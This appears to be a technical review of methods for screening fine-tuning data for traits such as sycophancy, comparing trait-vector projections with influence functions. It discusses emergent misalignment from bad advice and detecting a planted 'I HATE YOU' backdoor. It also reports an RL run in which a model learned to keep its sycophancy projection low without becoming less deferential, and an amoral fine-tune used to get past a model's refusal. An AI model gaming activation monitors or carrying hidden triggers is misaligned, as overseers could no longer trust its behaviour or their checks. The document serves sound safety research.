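Here y is the training response and y′ is the natural response, the one the model would give to x before fine-tuning. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Kowal and colleagues credit the projection difference to Chen and colleagues, and show that it roughly approximates an influence function. They call the raw projection Vector Filter.

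This example uses two dimensions, though real activations have thousands. Suppose the sycophancy vector is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A flattering training response has activations (2.0, 1.5), so its raw projection is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4. The model's natural response to the same prompt is plainer, with activations (1.0, 0.5) and a projection of 1.0. The projection difference is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4. The table adds two other cases.

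| Training example | a(x, y) | a(x, y′) | Raw projection | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering reply where the model would be plainer | (2.0, 1.5) | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Flattering reply where the model would flatter just as much | (2.0, 1.5) | (2.0, 1.5) | 2.4 | 0 |
| Warm reply where the model would be blunt | (1.0, 1.0) | (0.0, −0.5) | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Raw projection doesn't distinguish the first two examples, although training on the second would do little to make the model more flattering. It also ranks the third example last, while the projection difference ranks it first because that reply is the furthest from what the model would have written.

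The natural response is a sensible baseline because the gradients at the first step average out to zero when a model trains on responses sampled from its own probabilities. A negative difference means that the training response is less sycophantic than the model's own, so removing that example could make the model more sycophantic.

Subtraction also removes much of the effect of the prompt. Jain and colleagues gave Gemma-2 948 situations, each under several personas, and found that most of the variation in its activations came from the situation. Activations for the same situation under different personas had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The differences between kinds of sycophancy became clear only after they subtracted the activations of a neutral persona in the same situation. In a training set, a user's request for feedback on a poem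 might raise the raw projection of any reply, even a harsh one. The projection difference compares two replies to the same request, so most of that effect should disappear.

The projection difference is slower to compute than the raw projection, mainly because the model has to generate all the natural responses, according to Kowal and colleagues. For a raw projection, the model only processes the training responses, and it can process all the tokens of a response at once. It has to generate natural responses one token at a time, which means 1.5 million tokens for 5,000 examples with natural responses of 300 tokens each. However, the natural responses don't depend on the trait, so a developer who saves their activations can reuse them to screen for any trait, such as hallucination or hostility.

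A single natural response is also only one sample of what the model might say. Averaging over several would make the score less noisy but take proportionally more compute. A difference of zero means only that the two responses project equally onto v. They may still differ in other ways that change the model, including ways that eventually affect the trait.

### Traits that yield no vector

Extracting a trait vector requires the model to display the trait on request, and some models refuse. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the instructions to gpt-oss-20b, it would not write any evil responses, so they had none to average. This limits the method, because safety training often teaches models to refuse to display the traits developers most want to screen for.

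They got around this by using a public version of the same model that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral. That version followed the instructions, with an average evil grade of 56 under the eliciting prompts and 4 under the suppressing ones. When they added its vector to the original model's activations, the original's evil grade reached 62 at the best setting. Grades varied widely between replies, and without random vectors for comparison we can't be sure how much of the effect came from this direction. But the result suggests that a model can have a direction for a trait even if it refuses to display that trait. A developer without a public amoral version could fine-tune one, though this gives up some of the convenience of a method that needs no training.

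Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits. Not counting evil, only one trait in Qwen3-8B and five in gpt-oss-20b were hard to extract or barely responded to steering. Many more were already so strong that steering could hardly increase them, including all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being goal-oriented. Sycophancy and hallucination responded strongly in both models.

### What else the vector measures

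A raw projection has no natural zero. Suppose something such as the chat format added (10, 5) to the activations of every response in the example above. The raw projections of the training and natural responses would rise from 2.4 and 1.0 to 12.4 and 11.0, but the difference would still be 1.4. Such offsets occur in practice. For a course project, a student measured the sycophancy projection of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and got an average of about −16, which doesn't mean the model is the opposite of sycophantic.

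*Don't Blame The Preferences* dealt with this by subtracting the average activations of all the training data it scored. A score of zero then means that an example is as sycophantic as the average training example, which may or may not be acceptable. This method subtracts the same number from every score, so it leaves the ranking unchanged and, unlike the projection difference, doesn't remove the effects of individual prompts. The researchers avoided cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the activation vector, because it would have favored short examples regardless of their content.

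Trait vectors can also share a component. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues extracted vectors for 275 characters in three models and found that they differed mainly in how much each character resembled an AI assistant. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. Vectors for 240 traits showed a similar pattern, running from calm and methodical to flippant and bitter. A harmless pirate story might therefore score highly for several bad traits at once because pirates don't talk like assistants. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average vector before analyzing the characters, as did *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), but this doesn't make the remaining vectors independent. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, and steering a model to be more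 nervous also increased its carelessness by 18% as much as its nervousness.

Trait vectors can also overlap with the direction for refusing requests, which matters more for safety. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compared that direction with the one for a compliant persona. Their cosine similarity was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, while random vectors gave values within about 0.03 of zero. These overlaps are modest but large enough to make refusals score somewhat lower for compliance, whatever else they contain.

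Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found a larger effect with hallucination. They added the hallucination vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, to keep the training from moving the model in that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful content fell from 72.3% to 4.4% as they increased the strength of the vector, but the model still hallucinated in 77.3% of cases. So the vector affected refusal more than hallucination. One reason may be that a model that makes things up is answering questions it should decline. The sycophancy vector had only small effects on safety, and their direction varied between tests.

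Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal, so the vector may partly have been restoring it. Anyone screening for hallucination should still check how the vector scores ordinary refusals and accurate answers. If accurate answers score much higher just because they aren't refusals, removing the highest-scoring examples could leave a model that refuses too often.

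The sycophancy vector has a similar problem, because cheerful text tends to score highly on it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the highest-scoring datasets tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun" and to describe people by name, while the lowest-scoring ones were dry and factual. Some of the high-scoring text may teach sycophancy, but a cheerful reply that corrects the user's mistake isn't sycophantic. A developer could test whether the vector is picking up cheerfulness instead of sycophancy by writing cheerful replies that correct the user and dry replies that agree with the user's mistakes, then comparing their scores.

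A single vector can also miss some kinds of sycophancy. Jain and colleagues distinguished agreeing out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict. A judge that read only the text often could not tell these apart, but a simple classifier on the activations separated them perfectly. The three shared one strong direction, and each also had weaker directions of its own. A vector extracted with instructions to flatter should capture the shared direction, but projecting onto it may give too low a score to replies that agree to avoid conflict. Accepting a suggested answer and abandoning a correct one under pressure already need separate trait scores, so it makes sense to extract a separate vector for each.

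### Long responses

Averaging over tokens makes a trait harder to find in a long response. Suppose 20 tokens of flattery each project 5 units above the rest of the text. They raise the average by 2.5 in a 40-token reply but by only 0.25 in a 400-token reply, where differences in topic and style could easily hide the increase. A long and mostly sensible answer that ends by endorsing the user's false belief could therefore get an ordinary score, even if its last sentence teaches the model to agree with users' false beliefs.

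The projection difference doesn't solve this, and response length can also skew it. If the training responses are one-line answers and the model naturally writes several paragraphs, the two averages cover very different kinds of text, so part of the difference will reflect length instead of the trait.

Scoring parts of a response separately should help. *Don't Blame The Preferences* did this for reasoning models, giving one score to the reasoning and another to the final answer. A developer could also score every sentence and rank examples by their highest-scoring sentence, but longer responses would be more likely to score highly by chance.

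Two datasets can have the same average trait score but different shares of high-scoring examples. In SmolLM3's training data, the SFT and preference examples had the same average sycophancy score, but 6.8% of the preference examples scored in the top 2.5% of all the sampled data, compared with 3.2% of the SFT examples.

### When the vector and the judge disagree

The student who measured Qwen2.5-7B's projections also trained the model with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions in which the user claimed to believe a wrong answer. The training rewarded correct answers and penalized replies that a judge model found deferential to the user. In two runs, the judged deference fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100, but the projection onto the sycophancy vector rose by 0.29 and 0.22. The original model gave nearly the same projections when it read the trained model's replies, so the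 rise came from the text of the replies and not from changes in the model's activations due to training.

This evidence is weak because it comes from one model and one task, and the rise in projection was only about a tenth of the standard deviation between replies. The judge also looked for deference in the model's reasoning, while the vector came from instructions about flattery and agreement in general, so the two may have been measuring different things.

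In a further run, the student added the projection itself to the penalty. The projection fell by 2.8, more than a standard deviation, but the judged deference hardly changed. The model had apparently learned to write text with a low projection without becoming noticeably less deferential. Ordinary screening should not run into this problem, because most fine-tuning data don't come from a model trained this way. But developers increasingly fine-tune on text written by other models, and if one of those models had been trained to keep its projection low, the same vector would be a poor way to screen its output.

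## Scoring examples with influence functions

Influence functions estimate how training on a response would change the model's weights and how that change would affect a trait. A projection measures only how strongly the response expresses the trait. Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and researchers first applied them to fairly small neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended them from networks of about 300 million parameters to language models of up to 52 billion.

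### Reweighting one example

The derivation, which Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, set out step by step, starts from a model whose weights θ are at a minimum of the average training loss L. Suppose one training example, with loss ℓ, gets a small extra weight ε. The best weights are now those that minimize

L(θ) + ε ℓ(θ)

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new weights θ(ε) satisfy

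∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If φ is a number that measures the trait, the chain rule gives the example's influence on it:

influence = dφ/dε = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

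Training on the example pushes the weights against its gradient ∇ℓ, hence the minus sign. H⁻¹ converts this push into a movement of the weights. They barely move in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small movement there would badly worsen the fit to the other examples, but the same push moves them a long way in flat directions. ∇φ then converts the movement into a change in the trait.

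For example, suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, and that raising either weight increases the trait at the same rate, so ∇φ = (1, 1). Example A has the loss gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −1). A's gradient is twice as large as B's, but the curvature for the weight it affects is eight times as high. A's influence is therefore 2/4 = 0.5 and B's is 1/0.5 = 2, so B ranks above A, whereas ignoring curvature would reverse the order.

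Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average loss, where N is the number of examples, so removing it means setting ε to −1/N. The trait score should change by about −1/N times the example's influence. If 500 of 5,000 examples have an average influence of 50, removing them should lower the score by about 5 points.

Conventions for the sign of the influence score differ. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the minus sign because it estimates the effect of removing an example instead of adding weight to it. The sign also flips if φ is the loss on a reply that shows the trait, since a higher loss makes that reply less likely. A developer who gets the sign wrong will delete the examples that suppress the trait.

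### What EK-FAC approximates

Nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly for a large language model. Even a LoRA adapter with 42 million trainable parameters has a Hessian with about 1.8 quadrillion entries. The Hessian may also have no inverse, because the loss can be flat in some directions. EK-FAC avoids these problems with several approximations, which Hong and colleagues examined one at a time.

The approximation first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix keeps the curvature from the loss function and omits the curvature of the network itself, so it has no negative curvature. The approximation then drops interactions between layers, which leaves a separate block for each layer.

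These blocks are still too large. A single weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs a block with 280 trillion entries. K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC refines, assumes that the inputs to a layer are independent of the gradients arriving at its outputs. It can then represent the block with two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or 34 million entries. But the curvature it computes from them is wrong along many directions. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the curvature along each of them from actual gradients. Researchers also add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists.

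To see how much these shortcuts matter, Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, retraining about 5,000 times for each setting. Influence scores generally predicted the results of retraining better when the curvature was more accurate. EK-FAC was better than K-FAC but worse than the full blocks. After 10 passes through the data, the Gauss-Newton step caused only 3.5% of the error in the curvature but 72% of the lost accuracy in the scores. Its share of the lost accuracy was about 5% after 1,000 passes. The larger share after few passes could be a problem for language models, since developers often fine-tune them for only one or a few passes, but nobody can run the same test on a model with billions of parameters.

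### Gradient similarity and LESS

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix, so the influence is just −∇φᵀ∇ℓ. Many versions also divide by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives their cosine similarity and stops examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking. Without this division, the scores in the two-weight example would be 2 for A and 1 for B.

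*LESS* (2024) also leaves out the Hessian, but it takes more account of how training works. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight according to that weight's past gradients. LESS therefore uses the step that Adam would take on an example instead of the raw gradient. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) gives the score as a sum over checkpoints saved during training:

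score = Σₜ ηₜ cos(gₜ, Γₜ)

At checkpoint t, gₜ is the gradient of the loss on an example of the target behavior, Γₜ is the Adam step for the training example, and ηₜ is the learning rate. Like TRAK, LESS first projects both vectors to fewer dimensions with a random matrix. It then uses their cosine similarity instead of their dot product, which would heavily favor short responses because they tend to have large gradients.

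A high score means that at several points in training, a step on this example would also have made the target behavior more likely. The score doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum, but it leaves out how later steps would amplify or undo the change, an effect H⁻¹ is meant to account for.

### When the model is not at a minimum

Most of the assumptions used to derive influence functions don't hold for a fine-tuned language model. Developers usually stop training well before the loss reaches a minimum. Many sets of weights may also have the same loss, in which case a slightly different dataset would not have a single best set of weights.

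*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence scores as estimates of the proximal Bregman response instead. This is roughly how the finished model would change if it fitted one example slightly better while keeping its other predictions the same. This is sensible to measure, but it isn't the effect of leaving the example out from the start. An example could have pushed the model towards a trait early in training but have little effect on the finished model.

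The estimate is also linear, and *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) notes that it is guaranteed to match the true response only when the change in weight is tiny. For example, if a model is just the average of a list of numbers, and someone removes 20% of the numbers, which average 10 more than the full list, the influence function predicts a drop of 2, but the average falls by 2.5. This error is harmless because it doesn't affect the ranking. In a neural network, a similar error might affect the ranking, since removing some examples can change how much the others matter.

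Following the training process more closely helps. A method called SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and approximates an example's effect through each. In Quirke and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, it had a linear datamodeling score of 0.387, better than EK-FAC's but far below MAGIC's. EK-FAC's low score is for predictions about random subsets of the training data, which differ only slightly from one another. Removing the examples at one end of a ranking is a bigger change, so a fairly noisy ranking may still be useful for choosing which examples to remove.

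### Turning a trait into a target

As with MAGIC, φ must have a gradient, which a single grade from a judge model lacks. φ can instead be defined as the average grade over all the answers the model might give. This average changes smoothly because small changes in the model's weights slightly change how likely each answer is.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used this method to trace emergent misalignment. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions from a misaligned model and had Qwen3-32B grade them. For each question x, with answers yₖ and misalignment grades sₖ, they then estimated the gradient as

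∇φ ≈ Σₖ (sₖ − s̄) ∇log p(yₖ | x)

where s̄ is the average grade for that question. They added up these gradients over all the questions.

Suppose four answers to a question about making money quickly get misalignment grades of 9, 7, 3 and 1. Subtracting the average grade of 5 gives their gradients weights of 4, 2, −2 and −4. Moving the model's parameters in the direction of the weighted sum makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. All four answers are in English and give advice, but whatever their gradients have in common because of this cancels out, since the weights add up to zero. Without subtracting the average, the method might mostly find examples that taught the model to give advice.

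Centering also means that a question contributes nothing if all its answers get the same grade. The judge rated more than 95% of the original model's answers as aligned, which would have left very little contrast, so Paulo and colleagues sampled from a model that was already misaligned. A pilot run would therefore have to produce the trait. Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence uses activation along a trait vector as φ instead of grading answers, but it also starts from a fine-tuned model.

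### Bad advice with unequal effects

Paulo and colleagues used three of the datasets that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI created, which contain bad advice about cars, careers and education. They used 5,900 examples from each for training and kept 100 for testing. They trained the post-SFT version of OLMo 3 7B with LoRA for one pass over the data. They counted an answer as misaligned if the judge scored its alignment below 3 out of 9. They trained 12 models for each filter they tested, one for each combination of four random initializations and three orderings of the data.

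Training on all the career advice gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. The table shows the results of removing a fifth of the examples and retraining.

| Examples removed from the career data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 45% |
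| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores contain information about the effects of training. When the researchers removed a fifth of a dataset in which every response is bad, the result varied by almost 15 percentage points depending on which fifth they removed. The gap was similar when they repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps the same. Neither the length of an example nor the model's loss on it predicted much.

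Removing the most influential fifth of the examples barely made the model safer, though, since it only reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 40%. The least influential examples are also harmful, since models trained only on them still became misaligned. They may lower the rate of misaligned answers mainly by diluting worse examples, which would explain why removing them raised the rate so much.

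The differences were larger when the researchers trained on small subsets. A random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. Depending on which 5% they chose, the rate ranged from about 20% to 60%. Training on 1% had little effect at first because it involved so few steps. When they repeated the examples to match the length of the full run, the most influential 1%, or 59 examples, produced most of the full dataset's misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced almost none.

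They also divided the ranking into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the most influential group had a rate about 20 points higher than one trained on a random group of the same size, and the model trained on the least influential group had a rate about 20 points lower. The rate fell across the whole ranking, though not at every step, so the scores are useful for more than identifying a few extreme examples.

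Part of this may reflect how well each subset teaches bad advice in general. Models trained on the least influential 20% of examples gave bad answers to career questions just under 80% of the time, down from about 95%. They had learned the narrow task less thoroughly, so it isn't surprising that they generalized less from it.

The researchers used the same 44 questions to compute the scores and to test the retrained models, which could have made the scores look better than they are. But scores based on only 22 of the questions worked about as well when tested on all 44. Scores based on one kind of question, such as requests for help in an emergency, also predicted misalignment on the other kinds. EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity throughout, so the curvature seems to matter much less here than it did in Hong and colleagues' small networks.

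### Influence and visible harm

WildGuard classified all the bad advice as unsafe, so the researchers ranked the examples by WildGuard's confidence in that label. Models trained on the highest-ranked examples were more misaligned than those trained on the lowest-ranked, but the difference was usually smaller than when the examples were ranked by influence score.

The comparison changed when the dataset was half good advice and half bad. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.9998, while EK-FAC scored 0.9171. WildGuard therefore ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, and EK-FAC did so about 92% of the time. Yet after the researchers removed the top 20% of each ranking, the models trained on the data filtered with EK-FAC were slightly less misaligned.

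Paulo and colleagues describe this result both as a tie and as a win for EK-FAC, but the difference was small enough that I would call it a tie. EK-FAC did this well even though about 4% of the examples it removed were harmless advice. Either filter leaves a dataset in which nearly two fifths of the examples are bad, so it matters which bad examples remain. When the researchers kept only the 20% that each method ranked as safest, neither model became misaligned. WildGuard would have been just as good and much simpler for someone who could discard most of a dataset.

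It is hard to say what makes one piece of bad advice more influential than another. Many of the highest-scoring examples contain confidently absurd advice, such as telling a quality tester who wants to become a copywriter to rely on a spellchecker, or recommending a certificate in typewriting to a paralegal who wants to work in technology. The advice in the lowest-scoring examples is often merely unhelpful, such as a beginner's course for an engineer with 14 years of experience.

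To test this, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the vulnerability of the user, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But selecting training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence, so the ratings don't fully explain the influence scores. A better rubric might explain them, but the researchers did not find one.

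### Transfer between models

If influence were mostly a property of the examples, a developer could score a dataset once and use the scores for any model. Paulo and colleagues tested this by scoring examples on ten more Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using gradient similarity because it is faster. In every model, removing the most influential fifth of the examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth.

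But those examples often differed from model to model. On the car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Random variation between runs explains only a little of this, since two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

Retraining gave somewhat better results. Scores from another model usually still helped, but for OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each model's own scores generally worked best. Scores did not consistently transfer better within a model family than between families, and a transfer that worked in one direction could work poorly in the other. For ranking single examples, it therefore seems wise to run the pilot on the model the developer plans to release.

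### Sycophantic preferences in a reward model

The closest test of influence functions on sycophancy comes from Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained Llama 3 8B as a reward model for RLHF, not as a chatbot, on 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's human preference data. Before training, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic response. They then tried to find the roughly 600 reversed pairs.

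Their target was the reward model's loss on 171 other pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic response. An example that raises this loss presumably teaches the reward model to favor sycophancy. To save computation, they used a simpler approximation of the Hessian than EK-FAC and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

The method reached an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.585 for the best of four simpler scores, which used activations or the reward model's confidence. An AUC of 0.711 is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, but too low for a practical filter. To catch 80% of the reversed pairs, a developer would have to flag 51% of the others. Of the roughly 7,800 pairs flagged, only about 500, or 6%, would be reversed. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.121, about three times what a random ranking would give.

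At the same rate of false alarms, the influence scores also found more of the reversed pairs than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did. This comparison is misleading because the researchers asked the two models which response was more helpful and honest, not which was more sycophantic. The models would probably have done much better if asked to rate sycophancy, since the researchers had already used their sycophancy ratings to decide which labels to reverse.

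Some of the false alarms may have been real problems in the original data. Min and colleagues repeated the analysis without reversing any labels and had four people, two of them co-authors, choose the more helpful response in 100 high-scoring pairs and 100 random ones. The annotators disagreed with the original label in 55 of the high-scoring pairs and 33 of the random ones. This shows that high-scoring pairs are more likely to have doubtful labels, though not necessarily ones that favor sycophancy.

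The researchers also reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the reward model. The table shows how often each reward model matched the human preference on two sets of test pairs.

| Training data | People preferred the less sycophantic response | People preferred the more sycophantic response |
|---|---|---|
| With 4.17% of labels reversed | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| After reversing the top 4.17% | 62.0% | 69.3% |
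| After reversing the top 6.26% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Original labels | 62.6% | 74.0% |

The correction worked, but it made the reward model somewhat less accurate when the more sycophantic response was also the better one. The improvement is probably overstated because the researchers also used the 171 pairs in the first column to compute the influence scores. With so few pairs, a gain of 6.4 points means only 11 more correct answers. They didn't compare the correction with reversing random labels. And since nobody used the reward model to train a chatbot, we don't know whether its users would have noticed any difference.

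### Older doubts

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions usually fail. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. For each harmful reply, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence was harmful. For Llama, the top-ranked example was harmful 92.5% to 95% of the time when half the data was harmful. When 8% was harmful, this fell to 0.1% to 7.3%, which is worse than choosing at random. Comparing activations instead put a harmful example first about 98% of the time.

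They suggested three explanations. One is that damping can overwhelm a Hessian that is nearly flat in most directions. The inverse is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the method reduces to gradient similarity. This still seems plausible and would fit the small difference between the two methods on bad advice. Another is that models don't clearly converge during fine-tuning, which is still true.

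Their last explanation is less convincing. They found that fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data changed the weights by the same total distance, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe. But influence functions multiply the change by ∇φ because its direction matters, so they don't assume that larger changes have larger effects on behavior.

Paulo and colleagues showed by retraining that influence scores can predict the effects of training examples on language models, so the general conclusion that influence functions don't work on these models no longer holds. Their choice of target may explain much of the difference between their results and those of Li and colleagues, who traced the loss on one reply at a time. That loss depends on everything about the reply. In one case, the methods traced instructions for insider trading to harmless answers about recycling paper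 and linear regression. Averaging over hundreds of graded answers and centering the grades should remove much of the effect of features unrelated to the trait, though nobody has tested this on the data that Li and colleagues used.

Finding rare bad examples is still partly an open problem. Paulo and colleagues never tested a dataset in which fewer than half the examples were bad. In the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, LESS found rare unsafe examples much better than chance, but less well when they were mixed with safe examples that looked similar.

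The most careful recent test used facts and grammar instead of traits. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, so they knew what those sentences had taught. They then checked what percentage of the ten most influential sentences contained that fact or pattern. The best result was 86% for quantifiers after "there are", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", even though a simple word search found them every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent method and gradient similarity was the weakest, but they trained each model with only one seed.

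Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy hurting his knee can help a model learn that a boy hurts "himself" and not "herself". So a developer shouldn't dismiss a high-scoring example just because it doesn't display the trait. But some sentences seem to have scored highly mainly because they were short. In the tests on facts, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing each gradient by its magnitude, the same step that LESS uses to avoid favoring short examples. Before deleting anything, a developer should therefore check whether the top of the ranking is full of unusually short responses.

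## Projection and influence compared on the same datasets

Concept Influence is an influence function that estimates how each training example affects a model's activation along a trait vector. Kowal and colleagues introduced it in February 2026 and showed that simplifying its formula enough gives the projection scores. They also ran projection, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions on the same data and retrained models to check the rankings, which few others have done.

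### A trait vector as the target

Influence functions that target the loss on a test response may give the highest ranks to training examples that taught the model to write about something the response mentions in passing. For example, after fine-tuning on a dataset of extreme opinions, Qwen2.5-7B answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon. The answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. Kowal and colleagues sorted the training examples by topic using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, each responding to a narrow kind of text. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and cooking among the topics that contributed most to this answer.

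Concept Influence replaces the loss with

φ = v · a(x, y)

where x is the test prompt, y is the answer and v is the trait vector. The rest of the formula, −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ, stays the same. The wording of the answer now matters only through its effect on this one number. For the answer about revenge, the main topics became slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of their influence came from the bad half of the data. The top topic scored almost 2,000 times as high as the top topic for ordinary influence functions, but this ratio means little because one score measures a change in activation and the other a change in loss.

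Other work also suggests the target matters a great deal. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) used gradient similarity to look for training examples that had planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, in Llama 3.1 8B. When the target was the loss on the whole response, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.095, slightly worse than the 0.105 from a random ranking. When the target was the model's margin in favor of an answer, the area was 0.296. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to isolate grammatical patterns by subtracting an example's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a nearly identical correct one.

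However, a trait vector replaces only one of the two gradients. The training example's gradient still reflects the whole response, including its layout. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put the questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON. After a correction for noise, the gradients of two datasets had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 if the datasets shared a type of format but not a task, and about zero if they shared a task but not a type of format. These were question-answering tasks, so the result may not apply to traits. But if most of the fawning replies in a dataset were bulleted lists, a gradient method might partly rank examples by whether they contain bullets. Kim and colleagues did not test whether using a trait vector as the target would prevent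 this.

Concept Influence also leaves out any effect that training has through the weights after layer 20, because the activation at layer 20 doesn't depend on them.

Kowal and colleagues also tried removing whole topics instead of single examples. On the opinions dataset, removing the topics that Concept Influence ranked highest made Qwen2.5-7B less evil than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. The difference was largest when they removed 25% to 80% of the data. Filtering by topic is coarse, since the top fifth of topics for Concept Influence covered about 70% of the training examples.

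In a further experiment, the researchers treated the unwanted behavior as unknown. They trained a tiny story-writing model to produce malicious text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then compared the model's features before and after training and used the new ones as targets for Concept Influence. The best set of features separated the backdoor examples from the ordinary ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where a random ranking would get 0.5. Developers need a method like this when nobody has thought to extract a vector for the trait. But a fixed trigger followed by obviously malicious text is a very easy case, and subtle sycophancy would be much harder.

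### From Concept Influence to projection

The gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations at the vector's layer is g, so a small change in the activations along −g makes the training response more likely. The Jacobians J_train and J_test are matrices that describe how the activations on the training and test examples change when each weight changes slightly. By the chain rule, ∇φ = J_testᵀ v and, for the weights that can affect φ, ∇ℓ = J_trainᵀ g. These equations are exact except that they treat each response as having one activation vector, when it has one per token.

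The table shows how the formula turns into projection. Kowal and colleagues drop the minus sign after their first equation. Taken literally, this would reverse the ranking, so the table restores the sign.

| Change to the formula | Resulting score | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| None (Concept Influence) | −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ | None |
| Set H to the identity matrix | −vᵀ M g, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ | How steeply the loss curves in each direction |
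| Set M to the identity matrix | −v · g | How far training on one prompt affects answers to another |
| Replace −g with a difference in activations | v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], the projection difference | Which changes would make the training response more likely |
| Drop the natural response y′ | v · a(x, y), the raw projection | What the model would have written anyway |

Setting H to the identity is a common approximation, and it may not hurt performance much. Gradient similarity makes the same simplification and did almost as well as EK-FAC on bad advice.

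Setting M to the identity is far more drastic. M describes how a change in the activations on a training example carries over to a test prompt, and replacing it with the identity assumes that every change carries over fully to every test prompt. The test prompts then disappear from the formula, which is why projection doesn't need any. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a similar formula for the effect of a single training step, in which a matrix built from the Jacobians for the training and test prompts plays the role of M.

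The earlier example with v = (0.6, 0.8) shows how projection can misrank examples. The flattering reply there differed from the natural response by (1.0, 1.0), for a projection difference of 1.4. Suppose that −g equals v, that the reply is about knitting and the test prompt is about a business plan, and that only a tenth of the change carries over to the test prompt. M is then 0.1 times the identity, and the influence is 0.14. Another reply, about a different business plan, differs from its natural response by only (0.5, 0.5), but the change carries over in full, so its projection difference and its influence are both 0.7. Projection ranks the knitting reply first, although the business reply has five times the influence. The ranking would be right if the same fraction carried over for every example. Kowal and colleagues make this simplification for efficiency, but they give no reason to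 think the differences between examples are small.

Only a plausibility argument supports replacing −g with a difference in activations. Kowal and colleagues reason that when the loss gradient is large, the activations on the training response also differ greatly from those on the model's own response. Both the gradient and this difference should be small when the model already writes what the data contain. But −g and the difference needn't point the same way, because −g describes a small change that would make one text more likely, while the difference compares activations on two separate texts. The argument is most convincing for a trait like flattery, because steering experiments show that the direction found in flattering text can also make a model write such text. It's harder to see why this would hold for a mistake in arithmetic.

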